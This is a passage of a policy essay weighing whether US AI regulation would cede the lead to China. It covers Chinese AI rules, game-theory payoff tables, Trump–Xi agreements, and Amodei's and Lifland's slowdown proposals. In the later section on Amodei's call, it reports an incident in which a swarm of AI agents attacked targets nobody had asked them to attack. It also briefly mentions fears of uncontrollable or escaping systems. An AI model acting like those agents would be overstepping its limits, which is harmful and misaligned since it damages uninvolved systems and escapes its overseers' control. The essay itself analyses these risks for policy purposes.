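Sheehan's paper of July 2023 argued against Western analysts who dismissed Chinese rules as meaningless because the Party could ignore them, and against American politicians who cited the rules for political effect. At that time there was no Chinese catch-up to explain. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had called China's regulatory efforts a wake-up call because a rival might write the world's rules for AI. So in 2023 he was citing China as a reason to regulate, the opposite of the race objection.

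Sheehan was also fairly worried about the burden of the rules. The April draft of the generative AI measures would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which he thought might be impossible for chatbots. The final version, which came out just after the paper, asks providers to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The catch-up therefore took place under the softened rule, so it doesn't show what the April draft would have done to Chinese companies. That draft was probably much closer to the kind of regulation American companies fear.

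In 2023 he described the narrow rules as groundwork for a comprehensive national law, and thought a draft might appear that year or the next. By 2026 China still had no such law, and he counted the decision to avoid one among the reasons innovation had survived. This change of emphasis is sensible, but it means that China's experience so far offers little support for a single sweeping AI act. If Beijing passes the law it now promises, the results will be a better test of his explanation.

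### Content rules and frontier research

China's rules mostly govern what the public sees. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train the most capable model it can afford and use it internally without filing anything under those measures. The ethics measures of March 2026 may cover some research, but the work they list for expert review concerns people's behaviour, emotions and health.

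The safety standard has little to do with catastrophic risk either. None of its 31 risks involves a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. A 90% pass rate would be too low for such risks, since a model that helped with one weapon request in ten would be very dangerous. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable.

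This is a serious objection to using Sheehan's case to defend a slowdown. It is weaker against a disclosure duty or a test before release, because those don't limit research either. A company that pays engineers to test for bioweapons knowledge bears much the same kind of cost as a Chinese company that pays them to test for subversion, and the Chinese company has the added delay of waiting for permission. The two governments fear different things, but that matters little for the narrow question of how compliance affects competitiveness.

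China may be moving towards rules of the American type. At the same press conference in November 2026, the planning official said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and promised standards covering a model's whole life cycle. But to lighten the burden on companies, he also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can experiment under looser rules, as iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported. Companies do not yet have to follow any of these plans.

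### How firmly Beijing enforces

The softened draft of 2023 is the clearest sign that Chinese regulators give way when growth is at stake. Carnegie's later work finds that policy since 2017 has moved in cycles with China's view of its own technological and economic position. If officials tighten the rules when companies are doing well and loosen them when companies fall behind, then heavy regulation coincides with success partly because success permits it.

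It is also unclear, according to CSET, whether companies will follow the detailed standards while rushing to develop new models. Sheehan's comparison relies on the Chinese rules being a real burden, and a rule that companies can quietly neglect burdens them less than its text suggests.

China enforces its AI rules against at least some companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified that year, largely because of the labelling requirements. By July, the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree. In January a Chinese court heard the appeal in the country's first case of an AI provider given a criminal sentence over pornographic content. Since companies had filed or registered only about 2,200 services and applications by the end of October, most of those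 14,000 products were probably small or had never been through the registry. So the campaign shows that officials enforce the rules, but not that they are strict with DeepSeek or Moonshot. The months of waiting that Sheehan describes are better evidence of how the rules affect companies that build models.

### Whether China would have gone faster

Without these rules, Chinese companies would not have had to wait for approval and might have caught up sooner, and those that left generative AI might have produced something good. Such losses are hard to see afterwards, as with the European apps that developers never released. Sheehan's evidence is compatible with the rules having delayed China by several months, but he offers no estimate.

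How far China has caught up is also disputed. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag in the spring of 2026, slightly longer than the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, although the two used different methods. A ChinaFile contributor thought in June that the gap was widening, a month before Moonshot released Kimi K3. But even by the less favorable estimates, China did not fall steadily further behind over three years. A country with fewer advanced chips and a requirement for approval before release should have done so if regulation were as damaging as its opponents say.

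A better reply is that China was following. The same contributor points out that Chinese companies take much of their direction from Silicon Valley and, to some degree, distil their models from American ones. A company that can copy part of its rival's progress can make up for a delay more easily than a company at the frontier, which has nobody ahead of it to copy. The same rules may therefore slow OpenAI or Anthropic more than they have slowed Chinese companies. But if the gap is small because of copying, lighter rules in the US won't do much to preserve the American lead, and protecting models from distillation would do more.

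### American courts and agencies

Some of what made the Chinese rules bearable would be hard to reproduce in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration can issue a rule, find gaps in it and add another to fill them within a year. Congress rarely revises a technology law that quickly, and companies or advocacy groups would challenge an agency's rules in court. American companies also have to consider private lawsuits and what fifty state legislatures might do. Another ChinaFile contributor notes that each country has regulated AI much as it regulated the internet, China through many specific rules and the United States through markets, lawsuits and existing agencies.

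Approval before release might well be slower in Washington than in Beijing, at least in the first few years. American companies could appeal against a refusal or sue an agency that exceeded its powers, which Chinese companies can't do, but lawsuits take time too. Sheehan accepts that American regulators would find it hard to get the direct experience their Chinese counterparts have, and suggests building on CAISI, whose staff have tested models together with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a good argument for voluntary testing and for giving CAISI more staff before anyone makes testing compulsory, but a weaker one for a licensing system run by an agency that doesn't exist yet.

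Sheehan's case does refute the claim that any regulation means losing, which is the form of the race objection that Trump and many lobbyists have used. China has lived with heavier rules than most of those under discussion in Washington and has at least kept pace. This doesn't show that the rules had no drawbacks for Chinese companies, or that they would affect American companies in the same way. No Chinese rule tells companies to improve their models more slowly, so premise 2 is currently true for proposals to slow AI development. China's willingness to test chatbots for subversive answers is very little evidence that it would agree to a slowdown.

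## The premises that China would not follow and that losing the lead would be worse

Nobody knows how China would respond to an American slowdown, because no American government has tried one. People who hold premise 3 therefore argue from incentives, and their reasoning is usually a form of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

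### Two payoff tables

Suppose that the United States and China each either restrain their AI companies or race. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

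If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both restrained themselves. If this table is right, so is premise 3, and American restraint would not lead China to follow. An agreement that each side could verify might persuade China to restrain itself, because neither side could then race alone without the other finding out.

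The table assumes that the only danger in a race is losing it. But an AI that its developers can't control might harm everyone, including the country that built it. Say that such a disaster would cost each country 20 points and that the chance of one rises by 10 percentage points if either country races. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, which both countries lose in every cell where anyone races:

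| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Racing is no longer always the best reply. If China restrains, the United States now does better by restraining too (3 against 2). If China races, racing is still better (0 against −1). With these numbers, restraint is the better bet for the United States if it thinks China is more likely than not to restrain as well. If a second racer made a disaster still more likely, so that each country lost 4 points when both raced, the last cell would be −2, −2, and the United States should hold back even if China did not.

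Racing is worthwhile only when its gain exceeds the expected harm it adds. If winning gains one point and a disaster loses 20, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of disaster by less than 5 percentage points. If winning gained five points because dominance would last, the threshold would be 25 percentage points. So the first table fits someone who expects a permanent prize and a small risk, and the second fits someone who expects the prize to fade and the risk to be serious.

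Premise 3 depends on what China's leaders believe. If they think the second table describes their situation, the United States could restrain itself first, since China's best reply to restraint it can observe is restraint. If they think the first table does, they would take the opportunity to overtake the United States. The real contest also lasts for years, so each side has chances to watch the other and change course.

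### What the winner would get

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Many American policymakers assume something like this is at stake. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises their view, summarises it as "whoever gets to something resembling AGI wins".

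In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Dario Amodei defended the belief by arguing that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help build better ones. He wanted chip controls to keep China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. His company, Anthropic, likewise writes in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" because the leading countries can shape the rules for these systems.

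A short lead in AI could grow into a large one. Suppose AI made research ten times faster, and the leader reached that point three months before its rival. In those three months, the leader would make thirty months of progress at the old pace. But the rival would then speed up too, and it could copy some of what the leader had found. To make the lead decisive, the leader would also have to turn better software into power over a country with nuclear weapons and the world's largest manufacturing sector, probably within months. That may be possible, but it requires much more than leading on benchmarks.

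Fast self-improvement also makes a race more dangerous, because developers have less time to notice that a system is behaving badly. Anyone who cites it to show that the prize is huge should therefore raise their estimate of the risk as well. In the tables, both the gain and the harm go up, and it's unclear from the argument alone which goes up more.

### What China says it is aiming for

China's published plans mostly focus on spreading the use of AI rather than on reaching superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields including industry, science and public services. It sets no target date for superintelligence. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continued the initiative.

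If Beijing mainly wants productive factories and hospitals, it is not competing in the way Washington fears. A few months' lead in frontier models is then worth less to either side, and China would give up less by accepting limits on them.

But the same recommendations also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025, so some Chinese companies aim for it even if the state's plans don't stress it. China might also emphasise adoption because it can do that well while short of advanced chips, and might change its emphasis once it has more. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence also have little reason to fear it, which makes them less likely to join a slowdown for safety's sake.

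### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks premise 4 in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping its AI rules to stay ahead. Each country that drops its rules gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Nobody stays ahead for long, and everyone ends up less safe, as when both countries race in the tables above.

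Abiri thinks three promises of the Regulation Sacrifice are false. The first is a lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The lead at the end of 2026 is also only a few months, so he is probably right about this, unless self-improving AI makes a short lead decisive.

The second is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and BYD. This is the weakest part of his case. Some rules do help an industry, but Europe's privacy law halved the number of new apps. He needs to show only that safety rules for frontier models cost little.

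The third is national security. In the near term, he argues, deregulated AI gives adversaries tools for information warfare. Later it spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually it leads companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. The Trump administration opposes AI rules because of China, but it has acted on a similar worry. By July 2026 it had pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its most capable models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

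However, American rules don't bind a Chinese company that publishes its weights, and anyone who wants a model without safeguards can download one a few months later. The rules would therefore only delay misuse by outsiders, which helps mainly if defenders use the time. Abiri's argument is much stronger for accidents inside the leading companies, because the most capable systems are American, American rules apply to all of them, and an accident doesn't require an adversary.

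### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, produced a general commitment to "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more guarded about the new channels for consultation, which its introduction calls an "uncertain promise". In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the next talks to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The two governments still need to define what they might limit, so actual limits are some way off.

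Xi's visit to Washington in late September had a more concrete result. The official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, which contains two agreements:

- The two countries set up a dialogue about the dangers and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.
- They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", which the press called a hotline.

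Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the White House had confirmed the incident channel. Neither agreement limits what either country may build. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacks systems in the other, a hotline helps officials quickly establish that it was an accident. It could also build a little of the trust that the second payoff table requires.

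In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for all AI, as well as on farm products and energy. This account comes from the state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which doesn't mention the dialogue due that month. Trump also said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was unresolved.

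In public, then, China has asked for coordination while the United States has refused rules, which makes it hard to treat premise 3 as a known fact. But Xi risks little by asking, since a country that is behind gains from any agreement that slows the leader, and he has not offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres. It is fair to conclude that the United States has not tested whether China would accept binding limits.

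### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

China might slow down even without an agreement. If Chinese companies rely partly on distillation and on published American research, slower American progress would leave them with less to learn from.

The effect could be large. In the earlier example, the United States cuts its pace by 20% and a three-month lead lasts 15 months. If half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, China's pace would fall by 10%, the lead would shrink half as fast, and it would last 30 months. If all of it did, the lead would never run out. Dependence would help less in a full pause, because Chinese companies could continue to learn from models that already exist. They would have less left to copy as they caught up, but by then the lead would be nearly gone.

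Nobody has a good measurement of that share. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This suggests that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many months they gained. Chinese companies also publish important research of their own, and Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, which is hard to do by copying alone. Some dependence seems very likely, but the figure of one half is a guess, and a policy that depends on it would be risky.

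### Amodei's call and Trump's answer

On 12 September 2026, the heads of the AI companies that supposedly could not slow down for fear of China began asking to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

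He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where laws hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

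Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that an extra year is about four times the current lead over China. Coordination among American companies keeps them from losing ground to one another, but it doesn't slow China. For the United States to stay ahead, either chip controls would have to lengthen the lead a lot or China would have to slow down too.

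Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, and White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported wider backing from major developers. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports him saying that guardrails were possible, that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen", and that winning would help with the risks. A country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful, but the lead reduces the risk only if the country at some point gives up part of it to slow down, as Amodei had asked.

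In his best-known objection to Anthropic, David Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. Amodei mentions such accusations in his essay and answers that Anthropic has tried to put prudence over profit. Wanting to burden competitors is a weaker explanation when competitors such as Altman and Musk ask for the same thing, though established companies might all gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

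On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legal duties. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

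In May, Trump cancelled a voluntary testing order because it might interfere with the US lead. Four months later he praised voluntary audits, though China had made no matching commitment. He evidently doesn't believe that every form of unilateral restraint loses the race, though he often talks as if he does.

### A six-week delay or a pause

On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law that would require testing and let the government block both releases and internal training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using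 a much stronger model to improve the next one. He does not make these heavy rules conditional on China's agreement.

He still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But a week later he said he would support one if it were global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubted such a halt could last and preferred national rules combined with chip controls and limits on distillation.

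The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes nearly the opposite order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. The group would resume development only if that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. It would then proceed "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while trying to slow China down. So even these advocates of a pause accept the race objection as a limit on their fallback plan, though not as a reason to skip trying for a deal first.

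The group's model also gives rough estimates of how much time each measure would buy:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the rapid phase of AI progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

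The six-week delay slows progress so little because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the estimates for the longest wait are very uncertain. For the same reason, the delay shortens the lead of about three months by only two or three days. The longer wait would slow progress meaningfully, but if only American companies observed it and China's pace did not change, it could use up most of a three-month lead by the first milestone and all of it by the second. The race objection therefore applies much more strongly to Amodei's proposed law than to anything Anthropic has done so far.

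Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low requires many years of slowdown. If Amodei is right, the United States might gain enough time by tightening chip controls and slowing down somewhat at home. But if Lifland is right, the United States could not plausibly build a long enough lead and would need China's agreement, however hard that is to get.
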